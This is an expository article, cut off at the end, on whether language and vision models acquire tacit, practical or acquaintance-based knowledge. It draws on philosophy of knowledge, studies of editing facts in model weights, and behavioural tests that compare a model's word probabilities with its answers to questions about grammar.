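# Whether Language and Vision Models Acquire Knowledge That Is Not Stated as Propositions

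## What counts as knowledge that is not stated as a proposition

Non-propositional knowledge is knowledge other than knowing that a statement is true. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the standard example, and knowing what red looks like is another. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, dealt with people for most of its history, but the idea of non-propositional knowledge is now also applied to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to vision models, which learn from images and video. These systems acquire a great deal in training that no programmer wrote into them as a rule. Researchers disagree about whether any of it is comparable to a cyclist's balance or a native speaker's sense of grammar.

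Part of that disagreement comes from the phrase "not stated as a proposition", which people use for several different things.

### The kinds of knowledge

A proposition is something true or false that a declarative sentence can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Propositions* defines propositions as what people share when they believe or doubt the same thing, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. Propositions are distinct from sentences, since "Turin is in Italy" and its Italian translation express the same proposition. On Gottlob Frege's influential account, a proposition can be true even if nobody has ever thought of it.

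Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is the case, for instance that Turin is in Italy. Know-how is knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. The grammar of the verb "know" does not sort the two reliably. "Erwin knows where his cat is" contains no that-clause, yet, as Farkas (2018), in *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality*, points out, the widely accepted analysis is that Erwin knows a true proposition, the one that answers the question of where the cat is. Farkas looks to the standard of assessment instead: propositional knowledge aims at truth, and practical knowledge answers to reliable success in action. (Farkas also requires that the person has refined the ability by reflecting on it, which would exclude a good deal that others call know-how.)

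Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction between knowing how and knowing that its modern form by arguing that knowing facts, however many, does not amount to know-how. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagines a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about applying maxims would not solve the problem, because he would need to know how to apply that one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Knowledge How* gives a similar example. An instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil believes it but would still drown in the pool. Intellectualists, who hold that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge, often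 reply that the pupil knows the right proposition but not in the practical way that swimming requires.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides behaviour although its holder does not or cannot state it. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride. Similarly, people can recognise a friend's face at a glance, although almost any description of it would also fit millions of strangers.

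Polanyi also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but could not correctly identify them when asked. The experiment compared what people did with what they could report, and many tests of language models make the same comparison.

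The claim that someone "cannot state" what they know has a weak and a strong reading, a distinction that Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, takes from the German-language scholar Georg Hans Neuweg. On the weak reading, the person who has the knowledge cannot state it but an observer can. For example, a physicist can work out the rules that a cyclist follows without being aware of them. On the strong reading, nobody can ever put the knowledge into propositional form. According to Malik, Polanyi held the strong view. In 1962 Polanyi argued that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but that a learner who has practised every fragment must still discover the knack of combining them. This shows that a description is not enough to give someone the skill, but it is weaker evidence that no complete description exists.

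The word "tacit" describes how someone holds knowledge and leaves open what kind of knowledge it is. People kept back from cliff edges long before anyone formulated a law of gravity, and Malik counts what they took for granted as tacit propositional knowledge. But the label is easy to apply too freely. Ryle called it a "shuffle" to credit a skilful but untheoretical chess player with "implicit" knowledge of maxims he has never formulated, since a fool might have the same implicit knowledge and still play like a fool. Thomas Nagel objected to Noam Chomsky's claim that children have tacit knowledge of universal principles of grammar. As Malik reports the objection, these principles are so abstract that a speaker who read them would not recognise them as what she had been following, and Nagel cautiously compared language learning with digestion, an automatic process that nobody calls knowledge.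 Malik thinks Nagel's conditions are too strict, because they would also rule out knowledge by acquaintance. Anyone who credits a neural network with tacit knowledge has to answer Nagel's objection too.

Knowledge by acquaintance is knowing a thing or a quality through direct experience, as in knowing what red looks like. Bertrand Russell made it the foundation of all other knowledge. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1912), he defined acquaintance as direct awareness that involves no inference and no knowledge of truths. Looking at his table, he can say that its colour is brown and rather dark. These statements give him truths about the colour, but he doesn't know the colour itself any better than he did from seeing it. People also speak of knowing friends and cities in this way, and French has a separate verb for it, *connaître* rather than *savoir*.

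### Four claims behind one phrase

Someone who describes a piece of knowledge as "not stated as a proposition" may be making any of these claims:

- a claim about its source: nobody stated the content in the material from which the holder learned;
- a claim about report: the holder cannot state the content;
- a claim about format: the holder does not store the content in a sentence-like form;
- a claim about truth value: what the holder knows is not the kind of thing that can be true or false.

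Four everyday cases, with a person as the holder, give four different patterns.

| Case | Source: never stated to the learner | Report: holder cannot state it | Format: not sentence-like | Truth value: neither true nor false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Usually holds for a young child | Holds for many speakers | Disputed | Fails |
| Mental map of a town | Depends on how the person learned it | Holds in part | Holds if the map is literally map-like | Fails, if accuracy counts as truth |
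| Cycling | Largely holds | Holds for most cyclists | Disputed | Disputed |
| Seeing red | Holds for the look itself | Holds for the look itself | Holds on Russell's account | Holds on Russell's account |

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet". English speakers get this right before anyone tells them the rule, and many could not state it if asked. Yet the rule is a true proposition about English, and grammar books contain it. People can therefore learn to follow a rule that could be stated as a proposition, even if nobody has stated it to them and they can't state it themselves. It is doubtful that the rule is unstated in a large language model's training text, which comes from websites and books, including grammar lessons. Researchers who want to ensure that it is unstated have to control what goes into that text.

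A mental map shows how the source of knowledge can differ from its format. Suppose one person walks around a town for a week, while another reads that the station is north of the market and the church east of the station, and pictures the layout. The second person learned only from statements, but both may end up with something map-like, in which relations between internal states mirror relations between places. Either map can put the church on the wrong side of the station, so its content can be mistaken even though it is not a sentence. It is unsettled whether human minds store things this way. Defenders of the "language of thought" hypothesis hold that much of cognition uses representations with a sentence-like structure, which is why the table marks the format of agreement and of cycling as disputed.

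Whether the claim about truth value holds for cycling depends on the dispute over intellectualism. The cyclist's skill is better or worse, rather than true or false like the physicist's equations, and only intellectualists add that it also consists in knowing a truth about a way to ride.

Knowledge of the colour red is the hardest case for a system that learns from text. People often write about red, and a person blind from birth can know that it is the colour of ripe tomatoes and is closer to orange than to green. If Russell is right, knowing these truths does not amount to being acquainted with the colour. A system could in principle learn all the true propositions about how colours relate to one another without being acquainted with any of the colours.

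An experiment can therefore support one of the four claims without bearing on the other three. Removing a rule from the training data tests the claim about source, and finding a map-like arrangement inside a network is evidence about format. Neither result shows that the network has knowledge that is neither true nor false.

### What the evidence requires one to know about models

A language model is an artificial neural network, a system that learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes such a network as layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by the connection's weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The numbers that the units produce for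 a particular input are called activations. Unlike the weights, which training fixes, activations change with the input.

The basic training task is next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model computes a probability for each token that might come next, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be". During training, an optimisation procedure compares the model's predictions with the actual text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that is at first the same wherever the token occurs. Successive layers mix in information from the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers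 for "it" come to reflect that "it" refers to the class.

Chatbot developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, in a second stage called post-training. This stage affects how a model responds when someone asks it to state a rule, so it matters to claims about what a model can report.

Vision models have the same components as language models but take images as input. A common design cuts an image into small patches and gives each patch an embedding. The training task may be to name the object in a photograph, match a picture with its caption, fill in a hidden patch, or predict later frames of a video. A model trained on captions learns from sentences as well as pictures. Most of these models have no body with which to act on their visual input, and philosophers dispute how much this matters.

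Many current language models also take images as input, so a system called a "language model" may not have learned from text alone. Only studies of text-only models can show what a model can learn from text.

Researchers often use two tools to look inside a network. A probe is a small model trained on another model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations or weights to see how its behaviour changes.

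### When knowledge is usable

A successful probe shows that an observer can read some content off the activations, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner therefore set two conditions that an internal state must meet to count as representing a feature. The information condition requires the state to reliably carry information about the feature. The use condition requires that information to help guide the system's further processing and behaviour.

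Millière and Buckner use subject-verb agreement as an example. Researchers train a probe to distinguish singular from plural subjects in a model's activations, then test it on new sentences. High accuracy makes the activation pattern a candidate representation of number. Next, they remove the number information from the activations while changing as little else as possible. If the model then makes agreement errors it did not make before, this is evidence that it had been relying on that information. The model's original errors can also be informative. Suppose it writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe classifies the activations as plural, and shifting them towards singular corrects the verb. The error then looks like a case in which the model misrepresented the subject's number, though Millière and Buckner call such evidence defeasible and add that a full account needs a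 theory of what the internal state is supposed to track.

Usable content must also carry over to new cases. A learner that has memorised "the keys are" may fail on "the keys to the cabinet are", and one that matches each verb to the nearest noun will get most simple sentences right for the wrong reason. New sentences with a misleading noun between subject and verb help to distinguish these shortcuts from a grasp of subject-verb agreement.

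The same requirement appears in the older literature on people. Under Neuweg's definition, which Malik quotes, tacit knowledge shows itself in perception, judgement or action. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads a slave by questions to the solution of a geometrical problem. Malik finds no tacit knowledge in the slave, because before the questioning he neither answered correctly nor gave any sign of knowing the answer. Probing a network carries a comparable risk, because a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to compute a property that the network never uses.

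Usability is a fairly modest requirement, since a model could meet it without having beliefs in the human sense. David Chalmers has proposed looking for "generalized" attitudes that leave out what is specific to human belief. The remaining questions are whether trained language and vision models have usable knowledge that is unstated in any of the four senses, how an observer can tell, and how far the comparison with human knowledge holds.

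## Arguments about whether a trained network can know in this way

A trained network can do a task without holding a list of rules for it. Whether it can know how to do the task without such a list depends partly on an older dispute about human know-how. Ryle's most famous objection to the intellectualists in that dispute is that their view leads to an infinite regress.

### Ryle's regress and the intellectualist reply

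The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the regress argument from three premises:

- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, as intellectualists hold.
- Anyone who does something employs their knowledge of how to do it.
- Anyone who employs their knowledge of a proposition has to contemplate that proposition.

Suppose a cook uses her knowledge of how to make an omelette. If intellectualism is true, this is knowledge of a proposition, so she has to contemplate that proposition. But contemplating a proposition also takes know-how, so she has to contemplate a further proposition, and so on without end. She could therefore never make the omelette. Cooks do make omelettes, so at least one premise must be false, and Ryle concluded that it was intellectualism.

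Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001) by attacking the rest of the argument. A clown who tumbles on purpose employs knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips and tumbles does not. The claim that actions employ know-how is therefore plausible only for intentional actions. With this restriction, the regress continues only if contemplating a proposition is itself intentional, and often it is not. A driver who brakes at a red light employs her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to contemplate anything. The philosopher Carl Ginet had already argued that contemplation may be unnecessary altogether. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes automatically, which shows that she knows this will open the door, even if she never thinks of the proposition.

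Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, thinks that a regress argument similar to Ryle's succeeds, though he does not defend Ryle's own version. One later repair drops the requirement of contemplation and claims only that using a piece of propositional knowledge requires knowing how to use it. Ryle's example of a chess pupil who can recite the maxims but not apply them makes this claim attractive. Intellectualists answer that using knowledge is usually more like a reflex than an action. They add that if using knowledge always required further know-how, using know-how would too, and Ryle would face the same regress.

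Ryle also adapted a puzzle from Lewis Carroll that is easier to apply to machines. A student understands the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gives him another proposition, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too, but still does not see it. More propositions of this kind will not help, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. Intellectualists have replies here too, for instance that such a student has not understood the word "if". But the puzzle shows that a store of rules is useless without something that applies them. This holds even for a conventional computer program, whose instructions do nothing until a processor executes them. The processor does this because of how its circuits work, not because it looks up a further instruction. A network's weights similarly turn inputs into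 outputs without anything reading them as rules. If Ryle is right, the lack of stored rules is no reason to deny that a network has know-how.

Intellectualists do not have to deny that a trained network can know how to do something. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, holds that someone who learns to swim learns a special kind of fact, the answer to the question "How could you swim?" The swimmer has to know this fact in a practical way but need not be able to state it. So a network could have such knowledge without containing any sentences. It would need an internal state that amounts to knowing a proposition practically, and critics complain that nobody has explained clearly what "practically" means. Carlotta Pavese has tried to explain it by comparison with computer programs. On her account, to represent a task practically is to represent it as a combination of the smallest operations that the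 system can execute. A network executes small operations, but its success at a task does not show that it also represents them, as Pavese's account requires.

Some followers of Ryle object to this appeal to internal states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, anyone who brings mental representations into the dispute begs the question against him. On this reading, finding a representation inside a network would not settle whether the network knows how to do anything.

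Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that being able to produce a result is not enough for know-how. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe does not mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she unconsciously taps on the cigarette pack, which infuriates him. She can annoy Joe whenever she tries, yet she doesn't know how to, apparently because she cannot do it intentionally. Many philosophers conclude that know-how is the ability to do something intentionally. This condition is harder for a network to meet than any in the regress argument. A translation system can plainly translate, but whether it does so intentionally is at least as controversial as whether it knows how to.

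### Davies's middle position

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), the philosopher of mind Martin Davies described tacit knowledge as something between having explicit rules and merely conforming to a rule ("connectionist" is an older term for neural-network systems). His conditions for tacit knowledge do not mention intention. Budding (2025) applies his account to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*.

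A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and retrieves it when needed. Cyc, a long-running project in symbolic AI, has a database of statements that programmers can read. A question-answering system of this type might return "Paris" because its database contains the statement that Paris is the capital of France.

Mere conformity to a rule requires only that a system's behaviour match it. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. It conforms to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and those with floppy ears are dogs, but it may conform equally well to the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats and those with round pupils are dogs. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would help show which rule fits better, but that rule would still only describe the network's behaviour, not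 explain what inside the network produces it.

W. V. Quine raised this difficulty against Chomsky in 1970. He asked what makes it true that one particular set of rules guides speakers, if they cannot state the rules of their grammar and many sets fit everything they say. More observations do not always help. A device that turns 3 into 6 and 5 into 10 may be adding each number to itself or multiplying it by two. Both methods give the same output for every number, so nobody could tell from the outputs alone which one the device uses.

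Davies's answer was to look at the causes of the behaviour. He required three things of a system with tacit knowledge of a rule:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs represent something, so that an observer can say which of them concern the same matter.
- **Causal systematicity.** Whenever several transitions from input to output share a pattern of meaning, one component of the system is causally involved in all of them. Davies called this component a causal common factor.
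- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that are alike in meaning share some property that causes the system to send them to the same component. "Syntactic" here refers to properties of the input that affect processing, not to grammar.

Budding illustrates the conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions and has only two outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". The sentences and the city names refer to things in the world, so the network meets the condition of semantic description. It could get every answer right in either of two ways.

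In one version, the network has a shared mechanism for the Eiffel Tower that produces "Paris" for every sentence about the tower, whatever its wording. Another mechanism handles the Brandenburg Gate. In the other version, the network has memorised a list. Each sentence has its own path to an answer, and nothing connects two sentences about the same tower.

The two versions give the same answers on the sentences they learned, but an experimenter can distinguish them by intervening. The experimenter finds a component that is active when the network answers a question about the Eiffel Tower and changes that component so that the answer becomes "Berlin".

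| Sentence to complete | Before, in both versions | After, with a shared mechanism | After, with a memorised list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in …" (used to find the component) | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to …" | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| "The Sacré Coeur is located in the city of …" | Paris | Paris | Paris |

The change spreads to the reworded sentence only if both sentences depend on the same component. The Sacré Coeur is a check, because if the model's answer about it also changed, the experimenter would have altered something broader than one tower's location, such as a mechanism for everything in Paris.

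This largely answers Quine, but it does not single out one description of the rule. No intervention on the toy network could show whether the mechanism carries the content "is in Paris" or "is in the capital of France", because the network's outputs would be the same either way. Budding herself notes that how people describe an internal structure depends partly on the concepts they have.

### Davies's objection to networks and Budding's reply

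Davies did not think that neural networks with distributed representations could meet his conditions. These networks represent a thing with a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. For example, the word "coffee" produces somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Davies argued that if inputs about coffee do not all share a single property, nothing guarantees that they all activate the same component. The network therefore fails the condition of syntactic structure, and without that structure it is not causally systematic.

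Budding replies that Davies's requirement is too strict. In a language model, words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. She proposes a weaker condition, which requires only that inputs with similar meanings have similar embeddings and that this similarity leads the network to process them in the same way.

The proviso is essential because closeness is a matter of degree, and the embeddings of different things can be close. The Eiffel Tower and the Sacré Coeur are both landmarks in Paris, so their embeddings are probably fairly similar, yet a network that edits or recalls facts about one should not confuse it with the other. However, Budding may concede more to Davies than she has to. Embeddings do not vary with context at first, so two sentences that both contain "coffee" do share a property when they enter the network. The weaker condition is needed only when sentences refer to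 the same thing in different words. In either case, embeddings make a shared mechanism possible but do not show that one exists. Budding accepts that the evidence has to come from interventions.

### What editing a fact shows

She takes that evidence from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Kevin Meng and colleagues investigated where a language model holds facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which brings in information from other words, and a feedforward part, which transforms the numbers for each word separately. Meng's team corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original values bit by bit to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in the feedforward parts were important, and the team proposed that the feedforward parts of the middle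 layers store facts. They think of each feedforward part as a lookup table. The key is a pattern for "Space Needle", and it retrieves a second pattern, the value, which carries properties of the Space Needle such as its location.

To test this idea, they developed an editing method called rank-one model editing, or ROME. If W is a matrix of weights that turns keys into values, the method adds a correction built from only two vectors, a and b:

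W′ = W + abᵀ, chosen so that W′k* = v*

Here k* is the key for the Eiffel Tower, and v* is a new value that the method computes to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model gets no new training text about the tower.

The team then applied the same two checks as in the toy network, measuring whether the edit generalised to other wordings and whether it was specific, meaning that it left unrelated facts unchanged. A perfectly systematic network would score 100% on both. Budding reports that generalisation was high and specificity relatively high, but neither was perfect. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model also generated the statement that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This is more impressive than a correct paraphrase, because the statement follows from the edited fact rather than repeating it.

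Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, and a later study weakens part of it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work and found that edits elsewhere in the network were about as effective as edits at the places Meng's method had identified. So a successful edit at some location does not show that the model originally stored the fact there. The information could be spread over several layers, or the network could hold more than one copy of it.

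This affects the two halves of Budding's claim differently. An edit that spreads to many wordings is good evidence that those wordings share a path through the network, since if each sentence had a separate path, the edit would have affected only one wording. But the original fact need not have been located on that shared path. ROME computes a new value strong enough to produce the desired answer, and that value could override whatever the rest of the network would have contributed. Causal systematicity requires the component to be responsible for both the original and the altered answers. The tracing experiment bears on this more directly than the editing experiment does, but Hase's results cast doubt on tracing as a guide to where a fact is located.

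A further problem is that editing one fact may disturb others, or even cause the model to lose things it had learned, because the same units often take part in many unrelated computations. Budding treats this as an open empirical question. Too many side effects would suggest that the network has no neatly separate component for each fact, in which case Davies's condition would hold only to a degree. GPT-J, the model Budding discusses, is also an early one. She thinks it reasonable to assume that newer models acquire tacit knowledge too, because they perform better, but better answers could come from either more memorised sentences or more shared mechanisms.

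Even if all this evidence held up, it would concern knowledge of a fact. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is a true proposition that appears often in ordinary text, and a language model can state it when asked. The knowledge is tacit only because the network stores it in weights rather than in a readable sentence. Of the four claims people make when they call knowledge unstated, only the one about format applies here.

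Budding recognises a related distinction between two senses of "tacit". Suppose researchers use special tools to find where a network implements subject-verb agreement. The rule was tacit in the sense that it took work to discover. It is explicit in a deeper sense, because an observer can in principle describe what the structure encodes. Knowledge would be tacit in the deeper sense only if no observer could, even in principle, describe what the structures that guide behaviour encode. Meng's study offers no example of such knowledge, and it is hard to see how any editing experiment could, because the experimenter has to say which content the edit changes.

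An older argument from the philosopher Gareth Evans also casts doubt on whether a model's grasp of the Eiffel Tower's location is a good case of tacit knowledge. Evans argued that tacit states differ from beliefs because they serve only narrow purposes. A speaker uses her tacit grammar to form and understand sentences, but she can use a belief about Paris to plan a trip, win a quiz or correct a friend. The edited model used the tower's new location to describe a walk through Berlin, so by Evans's standard the stored fact looks more like a belief than like tacit grammar. Davies's conditions are not limited to facts, and applying them to a rule of grammar or to a skill with no familiar description would be closer to the original question.

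### Know-how without a rationale

In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies (2024) concludes, without looking inside the network, that a trained network can know in this way. He starts from people who are good at something and cannot explain it. Ryle's example was a wit who can make good jokes and recognise bad ones but has no recipe for them. In the 1970s, AI researchers building expert systems asked specialists for the rules behind their skilled work, but the specialists often could not say what rules they used, if any.

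Gillies then lists things that neural networks do well, including recognising images and speech, translating, and playing Go. In people, these are all cases of know-how. It's usually simple to check whether a person has know-how by asking her, for example, to play the piano or hold a conversation in Italian. Gillies concludes that, by the same test, the networks have know-how too.

Gillies argues that deep networks generally lack "knowledge with a rationale", which places a result within a wider theory that explains it and shows where it stops holding. He takes an example from Leibniz. The Greeks and Romans always saw day give way to night within twenty-four hours, and more observations from the same regions would never have revealed that this fails on Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. Astronomy explains both the rule and the exception. A deep network also generalises from instances, but people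 cannot follow how it does so. The image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012 had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and current networks are far larger. Gillies accepts that methods for explaining networks have had some success, and that people can partly understand a model from the data used to train it.

His practical advice follows from this distinction. An occasional odd mistake may not matter in translation, where a human editor will catch it. But a network that selects job applicants can't give a rejected candidate the reasons for its choice, and it may have learned to repeat past discrimination.

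The test of performance is too generous, though. Susie would pass it, since she does annoy Joe. Budding describes an image classifier, from work by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, that would also pass. It labelled pictures of horses correctly, but it was responding to a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection and had the same watermark, so the test did not expose the mistake. Gillies mentions similar cases, such as an image of an elephant that a network reclassifies as a car after someone alters a few pixels. He treats them as a reason for caution about applications, but they also bear on whether the network had the skill at all. A person who could identify horses only by a watermark would not know how to recognise a horse. Crediting a network with know-how therefore requires tests that change the incidental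 features of the task, or evidence of what the network responds to.

Gillies's notion of a rationale is also partly about the people who use the network. A result can be opaque to people even if the network that produced it has a good internal model of the subject. So even if networks do not give people reasons, as Gillies concludes, a network's own states may still represent the causes of what it predicts.

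### Instrumental knowledge and world models

In *From task structures to world models*, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul (2023) grant language models "instrumental knowledge". A model has this knowledge if it responds successfully to a suitably wide range of prompts, with answers that are often roughly true and relevant. This definition would cover any system that performed well enough, however it had learned. In the published version, Yildirim and Paul (2024) instead define instrumental knowledge by its origin, as knowledge that a system gains by using next-word generation as an instrument.

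They contrast this with "worldly knowledge", which draws on a world model, by which they mean a simplified representation that preserves the structure of the things and causes in some part of the world. For example, someone who grasps how objects move and respond to forces can work out that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball.

A model could have instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge. In Yildirim and Paul's example, a translation model may learn how phrases in one language correspond to phrases in another without representing what the phrases describe. They still think instrumental knowledge goes beyond knowing the patterns of a language, because the model has to infer its task, such as translating or summarising, from the text and adjust its predictions accordingly.

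Yildirim and Paul illustrate the difference with a small test of GPT-4. They asked it ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", GPT-4 wrongly answered in eight of ten attempts that it is easier to balance the cube on the sphere. They suggest that the model might have been comparing how plausible the phrases were as text, which works less well for less common wording.

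The test has the same structure as Davies's. If one mechanism for balancing objects had produced both answers, changing "ball" to "sphere" should have made no difference. The failure is some evidence against causal systematicity in this case, though it rests on one pair of questions put to a model from 2023. It also shows that a model can have a general mechanism for one subject, such as the location of a famous tower, and lack one for another.

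Yildirim and Paul offer a reason, based on compression, to think that predicting text could produce a world model. A network has too few weights to memorise all its training text, so it has to find regularities. Much of the text describes a world of objects and causes, and a compact model of that world would help the network predict the text. However, a network can compress the same text in many ways, some of which capture only approximate statistics of the words. Yildirim and Paul call it a leap of faith to suppose that language models recover the causal structure. They find the evidence from small artificial domains such as board games encouraging, but doubt that it extends to everyday language. They also point out that people often manage with a coarse model of the world, so a language model with a coarse model could still have some worldly knowledge.

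Gillies thus grants networks much the same kind of knowledge as Yildirim and Paul do, one that consists in successful performance. But Gillies holds that networks lack reasons people can examine, while Yildirim and Paul think networks may lack content about the world. A network could overcome only one of these limits. If researchers found a detailed world model in a network, Yildirim and Paul would have less reason for doubt, but a candidate whom that network rejected would still have no explanation.

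### Maps that can be right or wrong

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that if a network has a map-like world model, we shouldn't classify it as non-propositional knowledge just because a map is not a sentence. He aims to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. He argues that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system isn't enough, because an observer also needs to know whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them, and whether that is its goal or its prediction.

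Chalmers admits that map-like representations do not fit the usual picture, in which a proposition has parts arranged roughly like those of a sentence. But a mouse's internal map of its surroundings, like a person's mental map of a town, can be wrong, and one can specify its content without words, for instance as the set of possible situations in which the map would be accurate. Chalmers therefore counts such a state as a "generalized propositional attitude". He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the active attitudes would be in the activations and the standing ones in the weights.

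If he is right, finding a map inside a network supports the claim about format but counts against the claim about truth value. This would settle much of the argument over world models, where people sometimes treat "non-linguistic" and "non-propositional" as meaning the same thing.

Chalmers's category is very broad, however. He thinks that a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal, and that both can be treated as generalized attitudes, though he accepts that defining the conditions precisely will take work. Few people would say that a thermostat knows how warm the room is the way a person does. Such an attitude can be false, true by luck, or too isolated to affect anything except one switch, so anyone who wants to call it knowledge needs further conditions, such as Davies's requirement of a shared mechanism or a requirement of reliable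 accuracy.

Know-how fits the category of generalized propositional attitudes less easily than maps do. A map represents where things are, but it is not obvious what state of affairs a skill at juggling represents. The skill would fit easily on the intellectualist view, but opponents of that view say that know-how is directed at an act. Chalmers notes that intention can be understood as an attitude to an action and worship as an attitude to an object, and he concedes that it may be a stretch to count such attitudes as generalized propositional attitudes. Acquaintance fits less well than know-how, since on Russell's account it is not knowledge of truths.

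## Behavioural tests: what models do against what they say

Showing that a model knows something it cannot state requires two tests, one that measures the competence without asking for a statement and one that asks for the statement. Lazarus and McCleary used both kinds of test in their experiment with nonsense syllables and electric shocks. Psychologists call a gap between the two results a dissociation.

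The results have to be compared item by item, because overall scores can hide the gap. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right by each method, it may have got the same 80 right both times, or it may have got 20 right only by the first method and a different 20 only by the second, in which case the methods agree on just 60 items.

### A worked minimal pair

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A model that matches verbs to the nearest noun will wrongly prefer the second sentence.

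In the direct measurement, a researcher gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and reads off the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The model computes these probabilities whenever it produces text, so the researcher doesn't need to ask it a question. The alternative is to ask a metalinguistic question, which is a question about language itself. The researcher quotes the same fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. The probabilities in this table are invented.

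| Method | P("are") | P("is") | log P("are") − log P("is") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | 0.30 | 0.06 | +1.61 |
| Metalinguistic question | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |

The rows do not add up to 1 because other words could follow. In the last column, a positive number means that the model gives the grammatical verb the higher probability, and the size of the number shows by how much. This imaginary model would usually write the right verb and, if asked, would more often name the wrong one. Where two sentences differ earlier on, researchers compare the probabilities of the whole sentences, which they get by adding up the logarithms of the word probabilities:

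log P(sentence) = Σₙ log P(wordₙ | all earlier words)

### Prompts against probabilities

Some linguists had drawn broad conclusions about language models solely from their answers to questions. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-3 whether sentences with rare constructions were grammatical, and concluded from its answers that it did not understand even common words. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether asking a model such questions measures what it has learned about language. They pointed out that the answer depends both on whether the model has learned the pattern and on whether it can report the result of applying it.

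Hu and Levy (2023) gave six models four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judging single sentences, and choosing the better sentence of a minimal pair. For each task they compared the probabilities read directly from the model with its answers to three wordings of a metalinguistic prompt, which asks the model about the language itself. The direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The prompts did better when the model saw both sentences of a pair together. Answers matched the probabilities less closely as the task and the wording became less like plain word prediction.

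Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a metalinguistic question is not good evidence that a model lacks the relevant pattern. They compared this to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, in which a speaker's slips may not reflect her knowledge of the language. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction does not apply to language models, because a model has no further time or resources to correct an error. Hu and Levy replied that the correct information can be present in a model's probabilities even when its answer is wrong. However, the models they tested were small or are now old. The largest were versions of GPT-3.5, and none was a chat model.

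Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection of English test sentences, and 378 pairs that linguists had published as examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They asked the models for judgements using eight prompts, some about which sentence in a pair was better and others about one sentence at a time.

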